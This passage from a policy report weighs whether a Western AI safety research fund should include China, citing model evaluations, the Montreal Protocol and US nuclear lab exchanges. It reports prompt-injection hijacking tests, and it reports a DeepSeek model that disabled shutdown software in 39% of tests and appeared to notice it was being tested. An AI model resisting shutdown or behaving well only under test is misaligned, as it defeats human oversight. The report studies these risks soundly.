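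But buyers mostly reward safety that protects them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) fits this pattern. GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. CAISI tried to hijack it by planting hostile instructions in the emails and documents it read while working for a user. Hijacking of this kind hurts the customer, and none of the publicly available attacks succeeded. Yet the model never refused in ten tasks that involved writing software exploits, and it answered sensitive biological questions much more often than American models did. A cyberattack or a pathogen would mostly hurt people other than the customer.

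Buyers don't wait for safety results either. In the week after its release on 17 October 2026, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many models. Fangcun AI, an independent Chinese group, was still testing it at the time, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026).

### What membership could add

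Membership might still raise adoption by giving Chinese developers more trust in the results, a role in designing them, or money towards the cost of using them.

Trust matters least for a method that engineers can test themselves. If a monitoring technique catches deceptive answers in a Chinese model, the developer has little reason to care who paid for it. Trust matters more for results that outsiders can't reproduce, such as a score on a private test. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed in March 2026 that countries explore ways to recognise one another's evaluation results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. He was speaking as chair of a new AI safety group in TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee. Testing bodies could agree to recognise each other's results without sharing a budget.

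A role in the design is probably worth more, because the two countries' companies release their models differently. Leading American developers run their best models on their own servers, where they can put filters between the model and the user. Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so such filters offer little protection. A fund run by Western companies and governments would tend to concentrate on filters, while Chinese members would have a reason to press for safeguards that still work after a model is downloaded. The founders could also choose to work on those safeguards without Chinese members, since misuse of an open model can hurt people in any country.

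Money would help if cost were the main obstacle. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, several people argued that American chip restrictions leave Chinese laboratories with fewer resources for testing. Export controls were also the main Chinese complaint at the conference, so these people had a motive to argue this. Still, a company short of chips could plausibly cut testing before training.

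Lack of money is a less convincing explanation, at least for the leading labs. CAISI put Z.ai's market value at about $65 billion in July 2026. A month later, *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) described the company's "billion-dollar" bet on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. A grant from a fund the size of today's AI Safety Fund would hardly change such a company's decisions, but it could make a real difference to a small independent tester like Fangcun, which took no money from DeepSeek and had no private access to the model.

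### What Chinese developers have adopted so far

Safety frameworks are the easiest practice for outsiders to check. They set out which risks a developer tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a danger threshold. Companies that signed the voluntary commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024 promised to publish one. About a year later, none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, and compliance elsewhere was patchy. DeepSeek also did not join a second round of commitments within China. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek still had not published a framework.

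The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has gone further than the companies, though it doesn't decide what DeepSeek or Alibaba releases. In July 2025, it and Concordia published a risk management framework that builds on international practice and requires tests for extreme-risk capabilities before release. The laboratory's researchers also tested about 20 Chinese and Western models and reached findings similar to those of Western laboratories, according to the AI research newsletter Import AI.

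Those companies publish few safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine of those had the result available by launch. These figures probably make the companies look worse than they are. The companies averaged 95 releases each, which must include many minor versions, and the count goes back to years when few developers anywhere published such tests. The companies may also have tested privately.

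Independent tests give a better idea of how the models behave. Fangcun ran 34 evaluations on the DeepSeek model through its public interface and found it safer than earlier versions in several respects. But when warned that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, or 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown. The model often appeared to detect that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use.

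American evaluations are less flattering, and American politics affects how people use them. A researcher at the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) cited five CAISI reports since January 2025, called the safeguards of Chinese models consistently weak, and argued for going "on offense" against Chinese developers. CAISI's own findings on GLM-5.2 were more mixed. The model answered fewer sensitive biological questions than other Chinese models, though more than American ones. The comparison was somewhat uneven because CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai may use in its service. The test is still a fair measure of the risk from an open-weight model, though not of Z.ai's product, because an attacker would also run the model without those filters.

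The UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, also jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published their assessment after the model's release in July 2026 but before the planned publication of its weights. They found that K3's cyber abilities were well below those of the best models. By late October, Moonshot had curbed Kimi's use for offensive hacking, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. The timing alone does not show that the foreign test prompted the change.

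### Where the practices came from

Western influence is clearest in research and testing, where it did not require a Chinese seat in a Western fund. Fangcun's scenarios on blackmail and shutdown closely resemble experiments that Anthropic and Palisade Research published in 2025. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights in August 2026, citing safety. A Concordia researcher quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly doing so. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages for similar reasons in 2019.

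China developed other practices at home, mostly through regulation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reports that binding rules on labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents give Chinese companies stronger basic accountability than Western companies on some measures. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the second AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 issued in September 2025, showed growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control. The committee issued a third version a year later.

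The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, has tested models regularly since April 2024. But it doesn't say which company got which score, according to ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. The first round covered whether models sought power or were hostile to humanity, but later rounds were narrower.

Some domestic testing has little to do with the work a fund would support. The Asia Society found that Chinese regulators still concentrate on information security and politically sensitive content. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led benchmark covering data leaks and false answers. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that parts of the state's approach are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". A rise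 in Chinese safety testing therefore does not by itself mean that developers are using a fund's results.

The leading companies mostly don't publish thresholds, release test results at launch, or provide safe channels for whistleblowers, all of which would help expose or restrain them. Loss of control also gets less attention than misuse. CAICT ranked it a medium-to-low priority in a November 2025 report, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. In May 2026 Concordia found through its own monitoring of leading models that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

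### Western companies adopt unevenly too

If exclusion were the main reason for weak adoption in China, Western companies should be doing much better than Chinese ones. The two can be roughly compared using the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades, which came from seven experts, including one from Beijing.

| Company | Home | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
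| Anthropic | US | C+ | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | US | C | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | US and UK | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | US | D+ | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | China | D- | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | US | F | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | F | F | F | F |

The three highest-scoring companies are all Western, but among the other six, overall scores differ little by nationality. On the institute's scale, which runs to 4.3, Meta, xAI and Mistral average 0.77 and the three Chinese companies average 0.74. Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta on current harms, but all three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which fits the scarcity of published results. Six companies are too few for firm conclusions, and the grades partly reward disclosure. Two of the Chinese companies (Alibaba and DeepSeek) and two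 of the Western ones (xAI and Mistral) did not answer the institute's survey.

Mistral, the most telling case, signed the Seoul commitments, and France belongs to the network of AI safety institutes, yet the company came last and has still not published a full framework. The leaders, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approach a danger threshold, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). But the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* notes that implementation can be mixed and is hard to check from outside.

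Membership probably adds little to the chance that a country will adopt methods anyone can read and cheaply apply. In the previous section's illustrative calculation, a five-point increase in the chance of adoption lowered total risk by only 0.3 points. Membership could add more where the method is private, where Chinese engineers have to trust it, or where Western designers would otherwise overlook what open-weight developers need.

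### Paying a reluctant state: the Montreal Protocol

Governments have paid China once before to adopt a safety measure that other countries needed it to adopt. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty that Barrett contrasted with Kyoto, limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and foam. China stayed out at first. It used few CFCs per person but expected to build refrigerators for more than a billion people. At a London conference in March 1989, China and India argued that rich countries had caused most of the damage and should pay for poorer ones to switch to substitutes.

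In June 1990 the treaty's members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries the extra cost of complying. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later. The trade penalties that Barrett emphasised also pushed them to join, so the money was only part of the reason.

China became the fund's largest recipient, with more than $1 billion over the following decades. In 1999 the fund approved $150 million to phase out China's CFC production, and China reported in 2007 that it had stopped, ahead of the 2010 deadline. In 2013 the fund approved up to $385 million more to end production of the next generation of harmful chemicals by 2030.

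Cheating came to light in 2018, when Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that CFC-11, used mainly in foam, was disappearing from the atmosphere only about half as fast as before 2012. Emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, although countries were reporting almost no production. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternative.

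In 2019, also in *Nature*, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the source to eastern China. Using air measurements from Jeju Island in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, they calculated that the region emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000. This increase came mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei and made up at least 40 to 60% of the global increase. Chinese authorities inspected factories, and by 2019 the region's emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

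The breach was serious but small compared with what the treaty achieved, since global CFC-11 emissions had peaked at more than 300,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s. The fund had closed the large, registered producers, but it had not stopped small factories from going back to a cheaper chemical, and official reports did not reveal them. Scientists caught the breach because the gas drifted to instruments outside China, and the first published warning still came more than five years after emissions began to rise.

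### What carries over to AI

The Montreal experience supports covering a specific extra cost, agreed in advance, and having outsiders check the result. But because their participation was needed, China and India got better terms by staying out until funding was offered. A fund that announced it could not succeed without China would invite the same tactic.

The Montreal Protocol's fund could count tonnes of CFCs, compare them with a country's baseline and pay for the reduction. AI safety has no comparable unit, and a developer can publish a safety framework and ignore it, or train a model to behave well only on the tests a fund pays for. The closest equivalent to measuring CFCs in the air is examining published weights, but models that a company keeps for internal use leave no comparable trace and may be its most dangerous.

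Manufacturers could also replace CFCs at moderate cost, often by refitting a factory once. Safety testing costs money with every new model, and how much a developer loses from a delay depends on how close its competitors are, so a one-off payment would not be enough. Even cheap safety methods could be abandoned, as some Chinese foam makers went back to CFC-11 when it saved them money.

The third difference is wealth. China was poor in 1990, and donors could present the payments as help with a problem the donors had largely caused. Today it is the world's second-largest economy, with AI companies worth tens of billions of dollars, and few Western parliaments would pay those companies to test their own products. China could pay for its own compliance, while the fund supplied free tools and supported independent testers. A Montreal-style payment makes more sense for poorer countries that want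 to test the models they import.

### How a fund could tell whether its results are being used

Citations and downloads are easy to count but are weak evidence that a country is using the results. The steep rise in Chinese safety papers shows that researchers are reading and writing about safety, but a company can employ those researchers without changing what it releases.

Documents are slightly better evidence. A fund could record whether each developer has a framework, whether the framework names a threshold, and whether the developer publishes test results by launch. In SemiAnalysis's baseline for China, results were available by launch for 1.1% of releases. A fund should count Western releases in the same way, and track leading models separately so that dozens of minor versions don't obscure them.

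The best evidence is a change in how models behave. If the fund published a method for making models accept shutdown, it could repeat Fangcun's test on each new DeepSeek model and see whether the 39% figure fell without the explicit instruction. The testers would need fresh, private scenarios, because a model may behave well only on familiar tests. They could also look for signs that the developer used the method even to its own disadvantage, for example by postponing a launch after a bad result.

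None of these signs would show whether membership led Chinese developers to use a method, since they might have used it anyway. A fund could test this by taking projects of similar cost and difficulty, inviting Chinese researchers into a random selection of them, and comparing how many Chinese developers used the results of each group two years later. If the numbers were about the same, the founders would have little reason to offer China membership just to get its developers to use the results.

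## Sorting research topics by what they would give away

A Chinese partner in a safety fund would learn more from work on some topics than on others. Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident reveals almost nothing. Jointly testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon could reveal a good deal about both the model and the weapon. In April 2025 Bucknall and colleagues, 22 researchers at Western universities and think tanks, proposed a way to sort topics on this basis. They assessed four risks of cooperation in each of four areas of safety research.

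### Four risks of working together

Safety research can make AI more capable as a side effect, which researchers call a capability externality. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers like the ones they prefer. The method makes models less likely to produce harmful answers, but it also makes them far more useful. When OpenAI tested it in 2022, people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

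Cooperation might also help a rival country more than one's own. This worries the leading country most, because a country that is behind can gain from the results and from any computers, data or expert colleagues that come with the project.

Some projects expose secrets that have little to do with AI. To estimate how much damage an AI-assisted cyberattack could do to a power grid, researchers need to know the grid's weaknesses, and few governments would show those to a rival. A partner could also commit sabotage, for instance by planting a hidden way into shared software (a backdoor).

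Capability externalities depend much less on who joins the fund than the risks of leaked secrets and sabotage do. Chinese companies can read whatever the fund publishes, so excluding China limits capability externalities only if the fund also keeps its methods secret. Bucknall and colleagues point out that these externalities may be a reason not to do some research at all, even without partners.

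### How the four areas compare

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Allows sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

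Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as safety frameworks or rules for reporting incidents. They get the lowest risk ratings because drafting them mostly involves writing down what all sides already know and requires no access to a model. The remaining risk is political. World Trade Organization rules favour international standards over domestic ones, and Bucknall and colleagues say this has given China a pretext to impose telecommunications standards that its own companies had promoted, though they consider such misuse the exception.

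The ratings are also low because protocols involve little new research. A fund that paid only for protocols could safely admit anyone, but it would produce few discoveries.

Verification research gives away little because it confirms claims that somebody has already made. A method for proving how much computing power a training run used does nothing to improve the model. The partners can also agree in advance which facts they will check. One exception is formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification. It could reveal properties of the system that its own developer didn't know about.

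Secrets are a bigger problem for verification. Engineers who build a monitor into a chip may need to know how the chip works, and an inspector counting chips in a data centre can also see how the owner protects the building. Some proposed devices reduce this problem by working independently of the chip's design. A partner could also hide a flaw in the monitor and use it later to fake compliance. Researchers have proposed publishing the design and paying outsiders to find flaws, though they accept that some backdoors would be much harder to find than others.

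Infrastructure means the computers and software researchers use to run experiments. It is riskier because it has many uses. A computing cluster bought for safety experiments, for example, can also train a more powerful model. The first two ratings stay fairly low because plenty of infrastructure already exists and partners might notice if someone misused a shared system. The second reason applies to a cluster but not to software, which a partner can copy and run in private. Connecting a shared system to existing national ones could also expose how those are built. Testing frameworks such as Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot probably avoid exposing such details because they describe general procedures.

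Evaluations measure a model without improving it, but to find out how much harm a model could do, testers have to draw out its full abilities. Their techniques often work just as well in ordinary use. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt raised a model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from about 18% to 79%. Someone trying to build a dangerous system could also use a precise test to measure progress. Tests on biology or hacking draw on specialist knowledge that governments guard, while tests for false or biased answers don't. There is little risk of sabotage in sharing test questions, but more in giving a rival's testers access to an unreleased model.

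### What the ratings leave out

None of the 16 ratings is high. In several cases, "minimal" means that partners could avoid the dangerous part of a topic, such as the kinds of formal verification that uncover new abilities. Those ratings hold only if somebody makes sure that partners do avoid it. A fund would need technical staff with the expertise to notice when a harmless project changes direction and the authority to stop it.

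Bucknall and colleagues admit that their lists of risks and research areas are incomplete. They compare the areas with one another and don't conclude that infrastructure and evaluations should be off limits. They also don't weigh the benefits of cooperation. In the earlier example of two blocs, membership was worth having as long as leakage added less than 1.7 percentage points of risk. The ratings describe only leakage, and they are verbal, so they can't be compared with that threshold.

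A bigger gap for a fund is that the four areas leave out interpretability and methods for training models to behave well, which are among the main things a safety fund would want to support. Training methods would probably rate worst on the risk of advancing AI everywhere, as the example of human feedback suggests, but low on the risk of revealing secrets if the researchers worked with published models. Interpretability is harder to rate because a developer who understands why a model fails can use that knowledge to control it or to make it more capable, and nobody can tell when awarding a grant which use will matter more.

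Later work has extended the idea more than disputed it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) adopted the term "areas of mutual interest" for research that developers would want to share widely for their own sake. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses the term for research that they could share with little downside. Research could pass either test and fail the other. For example, a company might gain a lot by sharing something risky. Both editions give the example of Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but cooperate on safety. The comparison makes cooperation on AI look a little easier than it is, because regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft and the two manufacturers' home governments are allies.

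*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) looks instead for concerns that the two countries already share. A fund could combine both approaches by starting with topics that worry both governments and reveal little. But the paper is about dialogue, and two governments that can usefully discuss a subject may still be unwilling to open their laboratories to each other.

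### Counting only what the fund adds

Leakage from a fund is what the rival learns through it and wouldn't have learned otherwise. Suppose a grant to a joint American and Chinese team produces a paper, code and a year of conversations. If the Americans would have published the same paper and code anyway, only the conversations count as leakage. They could still matter, because colleagues tell one another which ideas failed and which settings made an experiment work, details people rarely write down.

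American and Chinese researchers already write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. Stanford's AI Index for 2022 counted 2.7 times as many of these papers as British-Chinese ones, the next most common pairing, between 2010 and 2021. In AI safety, China has been American researchers' main foreign partner since it overtook Britain in 2017. Bucknall and colleagues took their data from the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, which counted about 30,000 AI safety papers from 2017 to 2022. About 40% had an American author and 12% a Chinese one.

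The safety figures stop at 2022 because later data were incomplete. Political relations have worsened since then and leading companies have become more secretive, so joint work may be less common now than it was in the years covered.

Knowledge also spreads through people. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, and that researchers often change employers. Trade-secret law protects a company's documents but not the general skills an employee takes to the next job. Many of the researchers with Chinese degrees live and work in the United States, so the 47% figure doesn't measure how much knowledge reaches China, but it suggests that a small research fund would probably not be the main channel.

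Some evaluation methods are also already known in China. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that the Shanghai AI Laboratory uses some of the same methods as American and British testers. Sharing those methods with the laboratory would therefore give away nothing.

Companies no longer publish some information, such as how they train their best models or what those models do with the safeguards off. If a fund obtained this information from its corporate members and passed it to grantees, it would create a new channel for it. Founders should worry far more about this than about another co-authored paper.

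### The accusations of model copying

American companies say Chinese competitors have already taken a great deal without any cooperation. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, based on its own account records, which outsiders can't check. Developers everywhere use distillation in some form, so the dispute is about whether these companies broke the terms of service and evaded controls on who could use the models.

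The alleged copying needed accounts, payments and a way to disguise the users' location, none of which a research partnership supplies. Keeping China out of a research fund would therefore have done almost nothing to prevent it, and a grant to a Chinese university for work on published models would not have made it easier.

Access to private models is the exception, because companies often give safety researchers free use, higher limits or weaker safeguards, and a dishonest grantee could use these privileges to collect training data. The fund couldn't rely on volume to catch this, since a study that asked a model 1,000 questions 100 times each would produce 100,000 exchanges, not far short of the number Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. It would be safer for the fund's staff to run approved experiments themselves and send back the results. The fund should also keep research on detecting distillation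 away from the companies it is meant to catch.

### What China would fear giving away

Chinese officials also worry about leakage. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. In July 2025, after members of the US Congress had proposed that exported chips should report their location, China's internet regulator summoned the American chip company Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chips it sold in China contained a backdoor. Nvidia denied that its chips had one.

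The episode complicates the favourable rating for verification. A monitor that sits beside an AI chip and reports how the chip is used closely resembles the device the Chinese regulator feared. Western researchers may consider verification an easy subject for cooperation while Chinese officials consider it one of the hardest. American officials would presumably be just as wary of a monitor designed in Shenzhen. Inspecting the design may not satisfy either side, and each will probably want to build its own copies.

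### Sharing locks for nuclear weapons

*Keep your enemies safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines when states share safety technology for nuclear weapons with their rivals. Ding argues that the complexity of the technology matters as well as motive. A state can share a simple device by describing the general idea and letting the other side build it. Sharing a complicated one requires long contact between specialists, who have to trust one another and are likely to reveal more.

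The early permissive action links, the nuclear locks that the United States described to the Soviet Union, were simple devices of this kind. A weapon wouldn't arm until someone entered a code. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, discussed the locks in a public speech in December 1962.

Engineers built later versions of the lock deep into the warhead, so explaining the lock in detail would also mean explaining the weapon. The United States did not share this technology with China in the 1990s or with Pakistan after 2001. It did give Pakistan training and equipment such as intrusion detectors. Some Pakistanis feared that an American lock would contain a secret switch to disable their weapons. American and Russian weapons scientists were able to cooperate in more complicated ways in the 1990s, after several years of getting to know one another.

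Ding's argument suggests that a useful test for AI projects is whether engineers can explain a safety method without explaining the system it protects. Engineers can describe in a paragraph the idea of having a second model check each command an AI agent issues. But a monitor tuned to the internal workings of an unreleased model is hard to demonstrate without giving access to that model.

The comparison with AI is limited because a good method for controlling AI could let a company deploy a more powerful system, whereas a lock didn't give the Soviet Union a more powerful bomb. A method can therefore pass Ding's test and still have a large capability externality.

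### The weapons laboratories' exchange with China

In 1994 the US State Department asked for contacts between America's three nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) and their Chinese counterparts. Washington wanted China to join a ban on nuclear tests, and it suspected that Chinese organisations were supplying Pakistan's nuclear programme. The main partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons.

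The scientists worked on guarding nuclear material, controlling exports and detecting nuclear tests. Prindle (1998), in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*, describes the main project, a demonstration near Beijing of how to protect and track nuclear material in a storage room. China supplied the room, the material and the measuring instruments. The United States supplied sensors, an alarm display and accounting software. Prindle, who managed Sandia's part of the exchange, stresses that no money went to China.

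The exchange was small and closely supervised, according to *The Cox Committee Report*, a critical assessment from Stanford University by Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999). At its peak it paid for the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each American laboratory. Officials from the State, Energy and Defense Departments and the White House had to approve every topic. At Livermore, counterintelligence officers checked the backgrounds of Chinese visitors, briefed American scientists before each trip and questioned them afterwards. Delegations to China travelled as a group and brought their own interpreters. Chinese visitors could not enter areas where classified work took place, apart from the director's office.

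Meanwhile, a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox was investigating how China acquired American technology. In May 1999 it released a declassified report, which members of both parties had approved unanimously, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions*. The nuclear chapter, *PRC Theft of U.S. Nuclear Warhead Design*, alleged that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads over two decades. It listed the methods as espionage, the study of unclassified publications and extensive contact with laboratory scientists.

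There was good reason to believe that some spying had taken place. In an April 1999 assessment, American intelligence officials concluded that China had obtained classified weapons information by spying and that this had probably accelerated its programme. But they couldn't tell how much of China's progress came from spying and how much came from meetings with scientists, publications or its own work. The main public evidence was a Chinese document, brought to the CIA by an informant, that referred to information about the W-88, a warhead for submarine missiles. The FBI's espionage case against Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos physicist, collapsed in 2000, though he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secret information.

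The Cox committee accused the 1990s exchange of leaking weapons secrets, but no public evidence showed that it had. Johnston and colleagues found that the exchange's discussions never came close to information that could help China build weapons. They were not entirely neutral, since Marco Di Capua, who wrote their chapter on the exchange, worked at Livermore and had co-written a handbook with the Chinese participants. Some of the committee's evidence also remained classified.

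The best-documented gain from these contacts went to the United States. Americans from a weapons laboratory and the Energy Department visited nearly all of China's nuclear weapons facilities, according to AFSA, the American diplomats' professional association. What they learned about the depth and geology of the test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more accurately. In 1996 the institute that ran China's nuclear tests refused an American proposal to jointly analyse seismic signals from mining. Prindle reports that it feared revealing data that others could use to work out the size of past explosions.

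The exchange broke down in early 1999, soon after the Cox committee's first conclusions became public. Chinese institutes postponed visits and a project on verifying the test ban. Sha Zukang, China's chief arms control official, pulled out of a meeting at Sandia because he thought a Chinese official's presence at a weapons laboratory would inflame passions further. Some nuclear security cooperation resumed later, but Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) described a return to laboratory exchanges as still a sensitive subject.

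As far as the public record shows, the controls protected American secrets, but the exchange still faced an accusation. In *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky criticised the Cox committee for listing losses without weighing them against what the United States had gained. A fund could prepare for a similar accusation by publishing its list of approved topics, recording everything it shares and stating beforehand what it expects to gain from each joint project.

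AI founders should be more cautious than the nuclear laboratories in one respect. In 1987 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment judged that China's trouble absorbing advanced technology limited the harm from any transfer, but warned that the risk would grow as China improved. Chinese AI companies have no such trouble now, and they could use a hint about a training method within weeks.

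### Six proposals sorted

The examples below are invented. "Open" means Chinese researchers can join on the same terms as anyone else and the fund publishes the results. "Restricted" means they can join with limited access. "Excluded" means only members who trust one another on security take part. The law may further limit which of these options the fund can choose.

| Proposal | Decision | Main reason |
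|---|---|---|
| A common form for reporting AI incidents | Open | It needs no secrets and no access to models |
| Tests of whether AI agents accept being shut down, using published models | Open | Anyone can already run the models |
| A tamper-evident meter for AI chips | Restricted | Both sides must trust the design, but data centres contain other secrets |
| A shared computing cluster for safety experiments | Restricted | The same computers could train more capable models |
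| A private test of whether models help make biological weapons | Excluded | The questions and testing techniques are sensitive in themselves |
| A training method that makes AI agents more reliable on long tasks | Excluded | The gain in capability is large and immediate |

The reporting form is a protocol, and the partners would need to agree only on definitions and on which incidents are serious enough to report. Companies could still send the details of each case to their own governments. The shutdown tests are evaluations, but they don't involve weapons knowledge or private models. The fund should withhold some test scenarios from Western and Chinese developers alike until it has used them.

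Chinese and Western engineers could design the chip meter together, try to break it on commercially available chips, and publish the plans. Each country would then build its own copies. Nobody would visit a working data centre at this stage, since that would expose security arrangements without improving the design. Russian engineers could study the published plans, but they would not need to help design the meter unless Russia began training advanced models.

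The shared cluster is the hardest case to decide. Chinese researchers could submit experiments for the fund's staff to check, run and log, without getting accounts of their own. This would prevent most misuse but be slow and expensive, and many of the experiments could run on computers the researchers already have. The fund should build a shared cluster only if it can name experiments that need one.

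Even if China is excluded from the biological test, each side could still develop its own questions and compare with the other how it scores answers or guards against cheating. Bucknall and colleagues also mention early work on secure computing environments that keep test data private. If these became reliable, a Western tester could examine a Chinese model without showing its developer the questions, and the proposal could move from excluded to restricted.

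The training method for long tasks might well have a safety benefit, because an agent that loses track of its instructions can do damage. But companies already have strong commercial reasons to develop it, and excluding China wouldn't stop it from learning the method if the fund published the results. The fund should turn the proposal down unless the applicants can show a safety gain that companies wouldn't pay for themselves and the fund's members are willing to keep the method private.

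## Checking what national laws allow

No general American, European or British law bars China from a pooled fund for AI safety research. The limits apply to particular budgets, people, kinds of information and institutions, so a fund can be lawful overall but unable to pay for a given project. Sanctions make the limits on Russia much stricter. A fund's lawyers would ask whether a government may contribute, its scientists may take part, results and computing time may be shared across the border, and money may go to the institution that applied.

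### Whether a government may pay in

In the United States, Congress has to approve the money and can attach conditions to it. The best-known condition on work with China is the Wolf Amendment, which became law in 2011 as part of NASA's funding. The 2026 version, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), forbids NASA and the White House science office from spending money to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way with China" or with Chinese-owned companies. It also bars official Chinese visitors from NASA facilities.

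The two agencies can make an exception if they first consult the FBI and certify that the activity poses no risk of giving China technology or data that matters for national or economic security. They must also certify that it will involve no knowing contact with officials whom the United States has found directly involved in human rights violations. They must send Congress the certification, with the agenda and a list of the main participants, at least 30 days before the activity. NASA used this procedure in 2023 to let its researchers apply for Moon rocks collected by China's Chang'e 5 mission.

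The Wolf Amendment, which restricts NASA's work with China, would not stop most American contributions to a pooled fund. It doesn't cover the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, the government's AI testing body. It also bars only bilateral work, so even NASA could join a fund with several members. But officials sometimes apply it too broadly. In 2013 NASA staff turned Chinese scientists away from a conference on the Kepler space telescope, then reversed the decision after Representative Frank Wolf, who wrote the law, objected that it did not cover individuals.

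Congress has to renew the amendment every year. The 2026 spending act expired in September, and a stopgap law now funds the government at 2026 levels until 11 December, according to Nonprofit Brief's *OMB Grant Rule Freeze Signed Into Law* (2026). Stopgaps normally keep the previous year's conditions, so the amendment should still apply.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal spending, wants to extend the idea to all federal grants. Its May 2026 proposal (Federal Register, 2026) would stop grant recipients from using federal money for "bilateral or multilateral" collaboration with certain foreign countries and entities, including for travel and overheads. These include any "foreign adversary", according to the law-firm blog Inside Government Contracts (2026), a label the Commerce Department already applies to China and Russia. An agency head could allow a project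 that posed no security risk and served the national interest. Recipients could still work with Chinese partners using other money.

The rule applies to a pooled fund because it includes the word "multilateral". If an American agency gave a grant to a fund with European and Chinese members, the fund could not spend that money on joint work with the Chinese members. Dues paid under a treaty might fall outside the rule because they are not grants.

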